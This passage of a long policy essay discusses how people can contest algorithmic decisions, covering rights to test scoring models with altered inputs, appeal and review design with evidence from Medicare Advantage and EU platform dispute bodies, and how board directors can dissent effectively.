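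The two papers differ most over discrimination. Huang and Grote think Kenji, the job applicant whom the employer's model would have accepted had he been white, has a strong case even if the model performs equally well across racial groups. On Freiesleben and colleagues' formal account, his rejection might be epistemically correct, because a person's race can help to predict the outcome in data shaped by past bias. They know this and deliberately set ethical objections aside. But a process built only on their definitions would give Kenji no way to raise his complaint.

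### A right to change the inputs and see what happens

Stewart would make the rerun a legal right, which he calls counterfactual interrogation. Anyone who received an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part could ask for access within 30 days, even if the score had only advised a human. They could then submit altered versions of their application to a test copy of the system and get a score, a confidence interval and a percentile for each, but nothing about the model's internals. The test copy would have to be the version used in the decision, and if the organisation had not kept it, the presumption would go in the applicant's favour.

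Stewart's example is Maria, who is 58 and has a hiring score of 0.42 against a cut-off of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score becomes 0.71. Changing her name to Michael Gordon gives 0.58, and replacing "J2EE, SOAP" with "Spring Boot, REST" gives 0.69. The graduation year result is good evidence that her age counted against her. The result for the programming terms is weaker evidence, because the new terms refer to newer tools that an employer may reasonably want applicants to know. Stewart leaves such arguments to an adjudicator. A large enough change in the score obliges the employer to justify it but does not reverse the decision.

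He proposes four triggers, any one of which would be enough:

- the change carries the applicant across the cut-off
- it moves her by more than 15 percentile points
- it moves her by more than 5 points when she is within 10 points of the cut-off
- at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination

These may let too much through. Stewart estimates that about 8 per cent of changes would move someone by 20 points, and about 40 per cent by 10 points. A person who ran 15 tests, each with an independent 8 per cent chance of success, would have a 71 per cent chance of at least one success. Real tests overlap, which lowers the figure, but his threshold of 15 points is easier to reach than 20, which raises it. If most people can set off the trigger, the adjudicator learns little from it. Fixing a standard set of tests in advance would help, as would comparing Maria's results with how far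 the same changes move other applicants.

People's access to a system for testing would depend on the stakes. They could test systems directly in criminal justice, healthcare, employment, housing and credit. In content moderation, insurance and education, they would get limited access or go through a representative. For recommendations and advertising, they would see only aggregate figures. In fraud detection and national security, licensed representatives, regulators or neutral third parties would do the testing. The tiers omit public benefits and immigration, although a benefits claimant flagged for fraud would presumably need a representative.

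### Gaming, trade secrets, privacy and cost

Stewart's main protection against gaming is a limit of 50 queries per decision. He estimates that this covers less than 1 per cent of a typical system's possible inputs, while a standard check of protected traits takes only 10 to 15 queries. He also notes that Americans have tested landlords with matched pairs of applicants since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. This precedent is less reassuring for hiring, because a tenant who learns that a landlord discriminates by race cannot use that knowledge to get the flat, whereas Maria needs only one query to learn that she should write "REST" on her next application. Huang and Grote add that people who are already privileged find this kind of gaming easier. Still, if a single word makes an employer's scores jump, the tool is poor and the employer should want to know. Gaming is a more serious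 concern in fraud detection, where the person running the tests may be someone the system is meant to catch.

Stewart proposes allowing 50 queries per decision but, as a safeguard, capping each person at 10 a month across all their applications. That cap needs to change, because Maria would need five months to use her 50 queries, and the employer would have filled the job by then.

Organisations can cheat too, by making the test copy ignore changes that the live system reacts to. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests with unusual changes and require logs showing whether the system handles test queries differently. Applicants themselves can submit their original application unaltered and see whether they get the same score.

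Trade secrecy is a fairly weak objection to an interface that returns only scores, because a lender reveals little by showing a refused customer how her own score changes with different inputs. In practice, an employer that rents its tool from a supplier may say it has no power to grant access, so its contract with the supplier has to guarantee that access.

Privacy is harder to protect, because with enough queries someone could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive facts about other people. Huang and Grote explain that techniques to prevent this work only if the number of queries stays small, so more privacy means fewer tests for objectors. Huang and Grote would set the balance according to the stakes. Requiring every query to start from the applicant's own file would at least stop her from looking up her neighbour's score.

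Stewart cites costs of $5 to $10 for handling an American credit dispute and €15 to €50 for a GDPR request, and estimates that testing would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deployment. Those figures cover administration, but hearing the appeals is likely to cost more. Suppose a lender refuses 50,000 people a year and 4 per cent of them run tests. At €50 each, the 2,000 tests cost €100,000. If half lead to an hour-long appeal, the lender also needs 1,000 hours of staff time, a little over half of one full-time job. Freiesleben and colleagues respond to the cost objection by saying that an organisation unable to support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision at all.

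The cheapest measures should come first. For almost nothing, a lender can print the recorded facts in the refusal letter and invite corrections and further evidence. It pays to train 100 models only once for all applicants. It can then send every refusal on which the models disagree to a member of staff before the letter goes out, without waiting for anyone to object.

### What objectors and their advisers ask for

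*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Each read an invented letter in which their own city accused them of an illegal holiday let and mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750. They also received a description of the risk-scoring system behind the accusation, which was modelled on one that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use by January 2024. The description listed feature weights, such as +3.87 for the street code.

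All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they could not learn this from its weights. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. Most participants who knew little about AI were not interested in how the system worked, because they could not see how to use the information. Only those with experience of fairness in AI would have based arguments on the model's weights or how it was developed.

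An owner with a licence could send it in, but one who had never let the property had nothing to send. In this situation, some participants began to question the system itself. The formal account does not help this owner much, because there may be no overruling evidence to prove that the accusation is normatively wrong. Participants thought it unfair to have to prove their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One suggested that the city talk to the owner before issuing any warning. That seems right for accusations generally, since a score can justify an inquiry, but the city should need evidence of an actual let before it penalises anyone.

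Many participants wanted help from a third party with both legal and technical knowledge, and they thought challenging the whole system would be more feasible as a group. The sample was small and well educated, and participants were responding to an imaginary letter. People who rent out property may also find officials less daunting than benefits claimants do.

Advisers want somewhat different things. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for contesting a welfare-fraud detection system (*Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*). The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and interactive tools for exploring the model's predictions. They also wanted explanations to be short, easy to follow and considerate of how a client might take the news. Together, the two studies suggest that a right to test a system will help most when an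 adviser uses it.

Huang and Grote recommend case workers for this reason. Their example is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skill jobs after personality tests. He had earlier job reports showing that the condition did not affect his work, but he may not have realised that he needed to ask about the test. A case worker could have told him. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* found that people seeking public services in India and the United States were able to contest decisions because intermediaries supported them. The intermediaries made people feel safer about objecting, helped them write effective appeals and pressed officials to respond. Officials in India might otherwise have ignored an applicant, however good her evidence. An organisation that can't pay for both advisers and a testing interface should probably start with the advisers.

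An organization deploying AI should also ask the people affected what would reassure them instead of guessing. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted it, even when the researchers rewarded them for realistic answers.

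### When the objector rejects the rule itself

Under the formal account, an objector argues from the decider's own norms. This helps in negotiation, which matters because most disputes never reach a court. A lender, for example, will listen more readily to an argument based on its own standards. But this approach doesn't help someone who rejects those standards. A student who admits to using AI in an exam, and thinks the school should allow it, has no error in the record to correct.

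Ruth could be in the same position. Suppose her file is accurate, her true chance of repaying is 0.78, all 100 models lead to refusal and no further evidence exists. She may still think it wrong to turn away 100 people of whom 78 would repay. She would then be objecting to the cut-off, and testing the model would only confirm that the lender applied the cut-off correctly. She needs evidence of how many good borrowers each possible cut-off would exclude and which groups they belong to, which the lender can estimate from its own records. Even with that evidence, a reviewer who can only reopen her file cannot help her, because only the lender's management, its board or a regulator can change the cut-off.

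## Set up an appeal that corrects more than single cases

Suppose a lender's software counts part-time wages as zero. A part-time worker who is refused a loan appeals, an employee checks her payslips, and the lender approves the loan. But the software keeps refusing other part-time workers, most of whom will never appeal. Whether an appeal corrects more than one case depends on who hears it, what they see, how soon they must act and what they can order.

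### Who decides the appeal

The official who made the original decision can review it fastest because she knows the file. But to reverse it she would have to admit a mistake, and people find her review less fair than one by somebody new. A colleague would need little more time, but he has the same targets to meet. An outside reviewer is freer to disagree but takes longer and depends on the organisation for the file.

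Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, combines internal and external review. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment. A patient can appeal a denial to the insurer, and if the insurer upholds it, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In 2025, the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research group KFF. They reversed 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic external review.

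The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers check their own denials more carefully. Insurers also have a commercial motive, since losing before the independent reviewer hurts a plan's quality rating, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The three programmes cover different patients and treatments, so the gap may have other causes. Even so, other organisations could copy automatic referral, which requires no further action from the patient.

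### What the reviewer sees first

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, forbids platforms to decide users' complaints solely by automated means. A question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asks how the Commission enforces that ban. Even perfect enforcement would guarantee only that a human takes part. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight they call for, so requiring it makes faulty systems look acceptable. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

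Later experiments support his worry. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from the language model GPT-4o. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice, and all had taken a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent and those with flawed advice 73.3 per cent, so training and the freedom to disagree were not enough to protect the second group from the errors.

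*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a trial by Selin Everett and colleagues with 70 clinicians, found no clear harm from seeing the AI's answer early. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own scored 85 per cent, those who saw it afterwards scored 82 per cent, and those with conventional resources scored 75 per cent. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. But the AI scored 90 per cent on its own, so following it usually helped. Appeals are different because people bring them when they think the system is wrong, so the cases that reach a reviewer probably include more than the usual share of its errors.

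A reviewer should read the original documents and record a provisional decision before she sees the score or the AI's summary. She can then look at both, since they may contain something she missed, and explain any change to her decision. This takes longer than checking the system's answer, and she will still know that the system refused the applicant, because applicants only appeal refusals.

Who reviews the appeals also matters. In the annotation experiment with 2,784 people, Jacob Beck and colleagues found that participants sceptical of AI caught its errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. Extra work also discourages corrections, so upholding a refusal should take at least as much paperwork as reversing it.

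### Suspension and deadlines

Suspending a decision during an appeal protects someone whose home care is about to stop, but it does little for someone refused something she doesn't yet have. A hospital patient whose insurer denies her a place in a nursing facility stays in hospital whether or not the denial is suspended. KFF reports that a first denial delayed such care by five to six days on average and that many patients pay a daily charge for the extra time in hospital. According to the Medicare Rights Center, patients who appealed nursing-facility denials waited about six days for an answer, and 17 per cent waited ten days or more.

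Suspending a decision during an appeal can also hurt third parties. Under the DSA, users can take a dispute with a platform to a certified out-of-court body. Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. In 16 per cent of its eligible disputes, users wanted their own content back, while in 39 per cent they wanted the platform to take down content that broke its rules. If every appeal suspended a removal, hateful posts would return while the people they target waited for a ruling. Suspension makes most sense when the decision would do harm that is hard to undo and delaying it would hurt others little. The reviewer should be able to end the suspension early if an appeal looks hopeless.

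For refusals, the deadline matters more. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about a picture Facebook had removed and got it back in March 2026. That delay may be tolerable for an art photograph, but restoring a post about an election that late would be useless. If the deadline is very short, though, a hurried reviewer is more likely to accept the system's decision.

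A deadline also needs a consequence for platforms that miss it. Appeals Centre Europe gives a platform 30 days to hand over the disputed content. If the platform doesn't, the centre may decide for the user by default. It made 7,378 default decisions in the year, 72 per cent of the total. They were especially common for suspended accounts, where more than 5,000 eligible disputes produced fewer than 150 decisions based on the content. The rulings are not binding, so a platform can ignore both the request for the content and the default decision. If platforms had to obey default decisions, they would have a strong incentive to cooperate.

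### The standard of review and the remedy

A reviewer can decide a case afresh or ask only whether the original decision was reasonable. Deferring to the original decision costs less and keeps similar cases consistent, and it makes some sense when an experienced official has met the applicant. It works badly for a model's output, because a refusal that follows from the recorded inputs will nearly always look reasonable, even when those inputs are wrong. The reviewer also has no reason to consider evidence the model was not given, such as Ruth's six years of rent payments. Fresh review lets Ruth rely on those payments, but it costs more, and two reviewers may disagree about the same file.

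Appeals Centre Europe uses an intermediate standard. It checks whether the platform followed its own policies, and considers human rights where those policies refer to them. A lender could have reviewers decide the facts anew and then apply its published cut-off, which would keep outcomes fairly consistent. Objections to the cut-off itself would need a separate route.

Sending the case back for another look is a particularly weak remedy when software made the decision. If nobody changes Ruth's record, the model will return 0.76 again. The reviewer should be able to approve the loan herself, or at least decide which facts the lender must use.

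A recommendation is the weakest remedy. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, explain that EU legislators made the out-of-court bodies' decisions non-binding because they feared privatising the courts. The concern is legitimate, but the results depend heavily on the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, covers cases from User Rights, a Berlin body where Eder and Russo work. Platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights thought right in 64.9 per cent of cases. The figure was close to 90 per cent for TikTok and around 13 per cent for Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe, another of these bodies, still doesn't receive consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the centre says platforms rejected or ignored many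 of them, so most of the offending content in those cases stayed online.

An organisation designing its own appeal doesn't face this constitutional concern and can bind itself to follow the appeal's orders. Those orders should also apply to more than the single case. Abiri argues that a credible second look needs remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule behind it.

### When one success should reopen other cases

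The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer overturns. The correction rate is the share of all wrong decisions, appealed or not, that get corrected. If only appealed cases are reopened, the correction rate is the share of wrong decisions that people appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed.

Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 2,000 people a year, 5 per cent of them (100 people) appeal, and reviewers reverse 60 per cent of those refusals. The appeal then corrects 60 wrong refusals, or 3 per cent of the total. Reviewers who reversed 90 per cent would raise this only to 4.5 per cent, and perfect reviewers would raise it to 5 per cent. If a quarter of the wrongly refused people appealed, the original reviewers would correct 300 refusals, or 15 per cent.

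Suppose that 800 of the 2,000 wrong refusals come from the fault with part-time wages. At the original rates, 40 of these applicants appeal and 24 win. If those successes lead the lender to find and correct the other 776 cases, the total number of corrected refusals rises from 60 to 836.

| Change to the appeal | Wrong refusals corrected | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 3% |
| Reviewers reverse 90 per cent | 90 | 4.5% |
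| A quarter of the wrongly refused appeal | 300 | 15% |
| The lender reopens all cases with the same fault | 836 | 42% |

The last row depends on how many errors share a cause. If every wrong refusal had its own cause, reopening would add nothing. If one fault caused at least about 250 of the 2,000 errors, reopening would correct more errors than the increase in appeals would. The result also depends on the lender finding and reversing the affected refusals. If it found all 776 remaining cases but its reviewers again reversed only 60 per cent of them, the total corrected would be about 526, or 26 per cent of the 2,000 errors.

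The search is easier when software made the decisions than when people did. The lender can repair the fault, rerun all the year's refusals and send those whose result changes to a member of staff. If an official had misunderstood the rule on part-time wages, their past decisions couldn't be rerun this way. Rerunning requires the lender to have kept the old inputs, and it won't help in cases where the relevant evidence was never in the file.

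One could reasonably object that reopening decisions spends money on some refusals that would stand after another look, and that it disrupts plans people have made around those decisions. Disruption is a weak reason not to tell someone that she should have had a loan after all, but a strong reason not to take a loan away. The same fault may also have led the lender to approve people it should have refused, and applicants would be afraid to appeal if doing so could expose those people. The lender should therefore reopen refusals automatically and leave past approvals alone unless there was fraud.

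Quick settlements can prevent an appeal from correcting more than the single case. User Rights lets platforms reverse their decisions before it rules, and they did so in 35.8 per cent of its completed cases. The user gets a faster result, but nobody has to establish what went wrong. An organisation should be free to settle early as long as it records the cause of every reversal, including those it calls goodwill, and somebody searches the other cases for the same cause.

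### What health insurers' and platforms' figures show

In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the denials appealed. Appeals therefore changed roughly 380,000 denials, or about 9 per cent of all denials. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the data do not separate denials of those requests from others.

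Figures for care after a hospital stay show how misleading a reversal rate can be. The nursing-facility figures come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the inspector general's review of 19 insurance organisations in June 2024. KFF reports the inspector general's figures for the other two types of care.

| Denied request | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials reversed |
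|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Appeals succeeded more than twice as often for nursing facilities as for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals, but the share of all denials that changed on appeal differed much less. None of these figures measures the share of wrong denials that appeals corrected, because nobody knows how many denials were wrong. KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the doctor sent a missing document. About 3.6 million of the 2024 denials drew no appeal. Assuming reviewers judged every appeal correctly, appeals corrected about 34 per cent of wrong denials if a fifth of the unappealed denials were wrong, but only 11.5 per cent if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. To find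 the actual rate, someone would have to review a random sample of unappealed denials.

There is some evidence that insurers learned little from the appeals they lost. They reversed more than eight in ten appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024, although persistent paperwork problems could produce the same pattern. The contractor naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's review and denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's appealed denials. An insurer that reverses that many appealed denials should review the ones nobody appealed, as the inspector general also suggests.

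The 2025 figures can't show whether this has improved. Insurers must publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number of appeals, so nobody can work out how many denials were overturned. The fall in that percentage from 80.7 to 67 doesn't establish a trend, because the newer figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests.

Platforms handle far more appeals than out-of-court bodies do. Users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). About 115 million complaints therefore ended without a reversal. The five out-of-court bodies whose reports Eder and colleagues compared handled tens of thousands of eligible disputes. The periods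 do not match exactly, but probably fewer than one in a thousand unsuccessful complaints went on to an out-of-court body.

The out-of-court bodies' overall reversal rates can overstate a user's chances. Appeals Centre Europe found for the user in 88 per cent of its decisions, including default decisions. The rate was 59 per cent in the 2,907 cases where it saw the content, and only 35 per cent for suspended accounts. User Rights considered the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases, but users got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7 per cent against Meta's platforms. The Meta figure is a better guide than the overall rate for someone with a suspended Instagram account.

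The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study for the European Commission published in November 2026, reached a similar view. It concludes that the mechanism is operating but depends on cooperation between platforms and the dispute settlement bodies. Better reviewers would not solve two of the five problem areas it examines, which are how platforms tell users about the bodies and whether they carry out the bodies' decisions.

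### AI on both sides of an appeal

Language models can now draft an appeal in minutes, and free services do so for American patients whose insurers have refused to pay. This could be the cheapest way to raise the share of wrong decisions that people appeal. It could also make it harder for an organisation to rely on most people giving up. An insurer that can predict who will appeal could deny everyone else at little risk, but the prediction becomes harder if anyone can produce a competent letter.

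The extra appeals will include many weak ones. Suppose the lender also rightly refuses 8,000 people, and they appeal at the same rate as the 2,000 it wrongly refuses. If that rate rises from 5 to 25 per cent, total appeals rise from 500 to 2,500. Unless the lender hires more reviewers, the time for each appeal falls from an hour to 12 minutes, and reviewers will miss more errors. They would still correct more wrong refusals than before if they reversed more than 12 per cent of the wrong refusals they reviewed. The greater danger is that the organisation will handle the extra work by letting software reject appeals, which would leave applicants with no human to persuade.

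Sullivan and colleagues, who work with an industry group of platforms, worry that free appeals reward quantity over quality. They describe a laboratory game by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate. Users paid a fee, refunded if they won, and the rulings were binding. The DSA allows a small refundable fee, but competition between the bodies has driven it to zero. Hungary's body charged about €10 until it dropped the fee in March 2026.

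A refundable fee might deter automated mass appeals against platforms. It would be a mistake for benefits or home care, where even a €10 fee could stop the people who most need to appeal. A better filter is to ask each appellant for one specific fact or document that the first decision got wrong or left out. The organisation should help those who can't supply it, because a drafting tool may write fluently about a rule but invent the facts of the case.

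Reviewers will use AI too, and if their model is related to the one under challenge, it may repeat the same mistakes. Suppose the reviewer's model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If its mistakes were unrelated to the original model's, it would flag about 90 of every 100 wrong refusals. If both models were trained on the same data and it repeated 80 of the 100 mistakes, it would flag only 20, and its agreement in the other 80 cases would look like independent confirmation. Using another supplier's model helps only partly, because any model given a file with the wrong debts in it will make the same mistake.

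An AI that assists a reviewer should work from the original documents and the appellant's own words. If one model expands three facts into four pages and another summarizes those pages in a paragraph, the reviewer may never see the fact that matters. AI is more useful after an appeal succeeds, when it can search thousands of old refusals for the same error.

### Four levels of challenge

An appeal also needs a way to move from one person's case to the system as a whole. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, proposes one for AI that cities use to plan public space. It has four tiers:

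- Informal correction: residents can ask the city to correct inaccurate documents or public statements about the system.
- Output contestation: they can challenge a particular result and have someone review the data and interpretation behind it.
- Use contestation: they can object that the city is using the system beyond its agreed purpose and ask for a pause during the review.
- System-level challenge: residents and groups can trigger an audit or a review that may lead the city to recommission the system or shut it down, if the harm is systematic.

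A city might decide which pavements to repair first by using a model that scores them from street photographs. A wheelchair user could challenge her street's score because the photograph hides a broken kerb. If the city began using the scores to plan police patrols, she could object to that use even if every score were accurate. If the model consistently missed broken kerbs, she could ask for a review of whether the city should keep it. Ruth's complaint about the lender's cut-off would also belong at this level.

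The scheme depends on who can act on a challenge. Mushkani proposes that a standing panel of 12 to 18 residents recommend a pause, a revision or a shutdown, that a council committee authorise the most important uses, and that an independent office hear appeals. Contracts would name an office with the power to pause or end the system, so that a supplier could not refuse. Mushkani acknowledges that no city has yet taken the framework through a full cycle of purchase, use, complaints and retirement, and that budgets, staffing and suppliers' property claims could all weaken it.

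Mushkani lists clusters of complaints among the events that should prompt a city to reconsider a system. An organisation adopting the scheme has to decide how many complaints make a cluster, and a low number seems better based on the lender's figures. A fault that causes 100 wrong refusals a year would produce about three successful appeals. If the lender looked for a common cause only after three successful appeals, it would miss the fault in about 42 per cent of years, compared with about 5 per cent if it looked after every one.

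## Seat directors who can dissent and keep them informed

Ruth's complaint about the lender's cut-off may reach the board. On a board of nine, any five directors can change the cut-off, and the other four can only argue. Whether those four provide an effective check depends partly on who chose them and partly on what the company's rules let them do after losing a vote. They also need to know enough about the system to object in time.

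### Directors who owe their seats to the people they oversee

An independent director may owe her seat to the managers she is supposed to watch. Dewally and Peck (2010) point out in *Upheaval in the Boardroom* that managers nominate the board candidates at most US companies. A director who wants to keep her seat therefore has a reason not to ask awkward questions. Outside directors also rely on those managers for the information that would expose bad management.

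The best evidence on how this affects behaviour comes from China, which requires listed companies to disclose directors' dissent. *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2013) found that independent directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them was gone. The last 60 days before either the chair or the director left made up 4 per cent of the average director's tenure but contained 27 per cent of the dissent. Directors had little left to lose in these periods, and they dissented at nearly nine times their usual rate.

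*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals cannot explain the results. Directors who shared a birthplace, university, former employer or military unit with the chair, chief executive or ultimate owner dissented less than their colleagues. Directors in their first term, who could still hope for the second and last term that Chinese law allows, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent. The average rate of dissent was 34 per cent, which is high because this comparison included only votes on which the independent directors disagreed with each other.

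A single longer term would free a director from having to please anyone to be reappointed. But it would also make a lazy director harder to replace, and the controlling shareholder would still choose the director in the first place, so someone else has to make that choice.

### How Italy reserves seats for minority shareholders

Italy has required listed companies to elect their boards by slate voting since 2005. Under the procedure described in *Dissenting Directors* (Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo, 2016), shareholders who together hold enough stock, generally between 1 and 2 per cent, can propose a list of candidates. The list with the most votes fills most of the board, but at least one director must come from the list in second place.

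Suppose one shareholder owns 45 per cent of a company and a group of investment funds owns 16 per cent. Some of the other shareholders vote too, and the controlling shareholder's list of candidates beats the funds' list by 53 per cent to 20. The controlling shareholder gets eight of the nine board seats and the funds get one. If shareholders had voted on each seat separately by simple majority, the controlling shareholder's candidates could have won all nine.

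A controlling shareholder might try to take the ninth seat with a second list of friendly candidates. Italian law therefore disregards the runner-up list if its candidates or backers have ties to the winning side. Any company copying the system needs this rule and someone independent to enforce it.

The reserved seat also depends on minority shareholders organising. In Italy the investment funds' trade association usually coordinates the funds' list of candidates. Even so, only 39 per cent of listed companies had a minority-elected director in 2014. At some companies the funds' list has won more votes than the controlling shareholder's but still supplied only a few directors. In some of these cases the funds had proposed only a few candidates, to avoid appearing to take control.

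A director elected by minority shareholders may hand her seat to the majority if she resigns in protest, because the rest of the board can usually appoint a replacement to serve until the next shareholders' meeting. The company's bylaws can require the board to appoint the next candidate from the list she was elected on. That candidate may have found other work by then, so the bylaws should also let the shareholders who proposed the list name someone new.

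### Whether minority-elected directors dissent more

Marchetti and colleagues searched company filings and the press from January 2003 to February 2016 for independent directors who had openly opposed their boards. They found 54 cases at 26 companies: 26 resignations, 23 votes against and 5 abstentions. They compared these with 73 cases in which independent directors left or abstained without stating any disagreement. Minority shareholders had appointed the director in 42.5 per cent of the cases of open opposition and 5.4 per cent of the comparison cases.

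The gap is large, but it does not show how often minority-elected directors dissent, because the study did not count those who stayed and voted yes. One director was also responsible for many of the conflicts in telecommunications. Italian companies don't have to publish how each director voted, so the study missed any dispute that stayed in the boardroom, and funds' nominees may simply be more willing to go public.

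Open conflict was also more common where different people served as chair and chief executive. The same person held both posts in 11 per cent of the conflicts and 29 per cent of the peaceful cases. Dissenters also earned more, an average of €113,269 against €45,433. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that well-paid directors have better alternatives and feel freer to speak. But conflicts also happened at larger companies, which probably pay more, so raising directors' fees might not lead to more dissent.

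Votes against the majority most often concerned related-party transactions (10 of the 23), which are deals between the company and people or businesses connected to it. Minority-elected directors have reason to object to such deals, because a controlling shareholder can use them to take money from other shareholders. It is less clear that they would object to an unfair algorithm that makes money for every shareholder.

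### What a dissenting vote achieves

Dissent is rare even where companies must publish it. Jiang and colleagues found 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. This happened at about 3 per cent of listed companies in a given year and at 0.6 per cent of board meetings. Only one director dissented on 597 of the proposals, and boards passed 92 per cent of all 859.

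Those figures leave out proposals that managers changed or dropped because they expected trouble. Khanna and Ma (2013), in a short account of their study, suggest that Chinese boards work harder to settle disagreements privately because the law makes them disclose any that remain. A board with no recorded dissent may therefore have very timid directors or very persuasive ones. To tell which, someone would have to compare the proposals' first drafts with the versions that reached a vote.

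Publicity also gives outvoted directors some influence. In the week of a dissent, Chinese newspapers published more than four times their usual number of stories about the company. Its share price fell by up to 2.6 per cent relative to the market, banks lent it less afterwards, and the securities regulator almost always investigated. This was possible because a 2004 rule requires companies to publish who dissented, on what and why. An Italian company can often announce only that its board approved a transaction, in which case outsiders don't know there is anything to investigate.

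Shareholders' reactions don't show whether the dissenter was right. In a study of Italian companies, share prices fell by an average of 0.7 per cent after a vote against the majority, and by 1 per cent when a minority-elected director cast it. They rose by 2.7 per cent after a resignation in protest. Investors may have trusted the dissenters and expected reform after the resignations, or they may have been glad to see a troublemaker go. The study had only 19 cases of each kind, and other company news may have moved the prices.

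Resignations from American boards provide some evidence that publicity can lead to change. Dewally and Peck studied 52 resignations that directors announced publicly between 1990 and 2003. About half of the directors criticised the company or blamed a conflict with management. In the six months after these criticisms, the companies replaced managers more often and their shares outperformed the market. But these companies had been doing badly, so some might have replaced their managers anyway.

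A board that wants its dissenters to be an effective check should let them do more than cast a losing vote and object publicly. It can require their separate consent for a short list of decisions. There are precedents in China, where independent directors have a veto over certain related-party transactions, and in Italy, where banks need a unanimous board for some decisions that involve a conflict of interest, as Marchetti and colleagues note. A lender's list might include moving its scoring model to a new use, ending human review, or changing the cut-off by more than an agreed amount.

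To discourage a director from using her veto to extract a concession, the company could require her to give written reasons and let shareholders other than the controlling one overrule her. For less important decisions, minority-elected directors could be allowed to postpone a vote once, for perhaps two weeks, while they get the documents they need. A delay like this would do the company fairly little harm.

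### Whether dissent costs directors their careers

A director will also consider what happens to her after she objects, and three studies give different answers. One, by Cassandra Marshall, used 287 observations of US directors who had resigned in open disagreement. Marchetti and colleagues summarise its results.

| Study | What the directors did | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, China, 2004–2012 | Voted against a proposal or abstained | They gained 0.15 more seats at other companies within three years than colleagues on the same board, but left their own board early more often (10.7 against 7.1 per cent) |
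| Ma and Khanna, China | Issued dissenting opinions | They were more likely to stop being directors altogether, with an estimated loss of more than 10 per cent of annual income |
| Marshall, US, 1995–2006 | Resigned in open disagreement | They suffered an 85 per cent net loss of board seats over five years |

The two Chinese studies measured different acts. Jiang and colleagues used each director's own vote. They explain that the other study used joint opinions from all of a company's independent directors, so its data cannot show who led an objection and who went along with it. Negative opinions were also far rarer than dissenting votes.

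The studies also measured different outcomes. The gain of 0.15 seats counts only seats at other companies. At their own companies, 44.6 per cent of dissenters won reappointment, compared with 55.6 per cent of other directors. For a director at the end of her first term, that 11-point gap would cancel most of the gain. The gain also went mainly to directors who had no press coverage or no other board seats, perhaps because other companies learned the most from their dissent.

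Marshall's directors had taken the more drastic step of resigning, and people who resign from a troubled company may be ready to stop serving on boards altogether. Executives of other companies also make up about half of independent directors in the United States but only 14 per cent in the Chinese sample, according to Jiang and colleagues. Such executives may be reluctant to recruit someone who has embarrassed a fellow executive.

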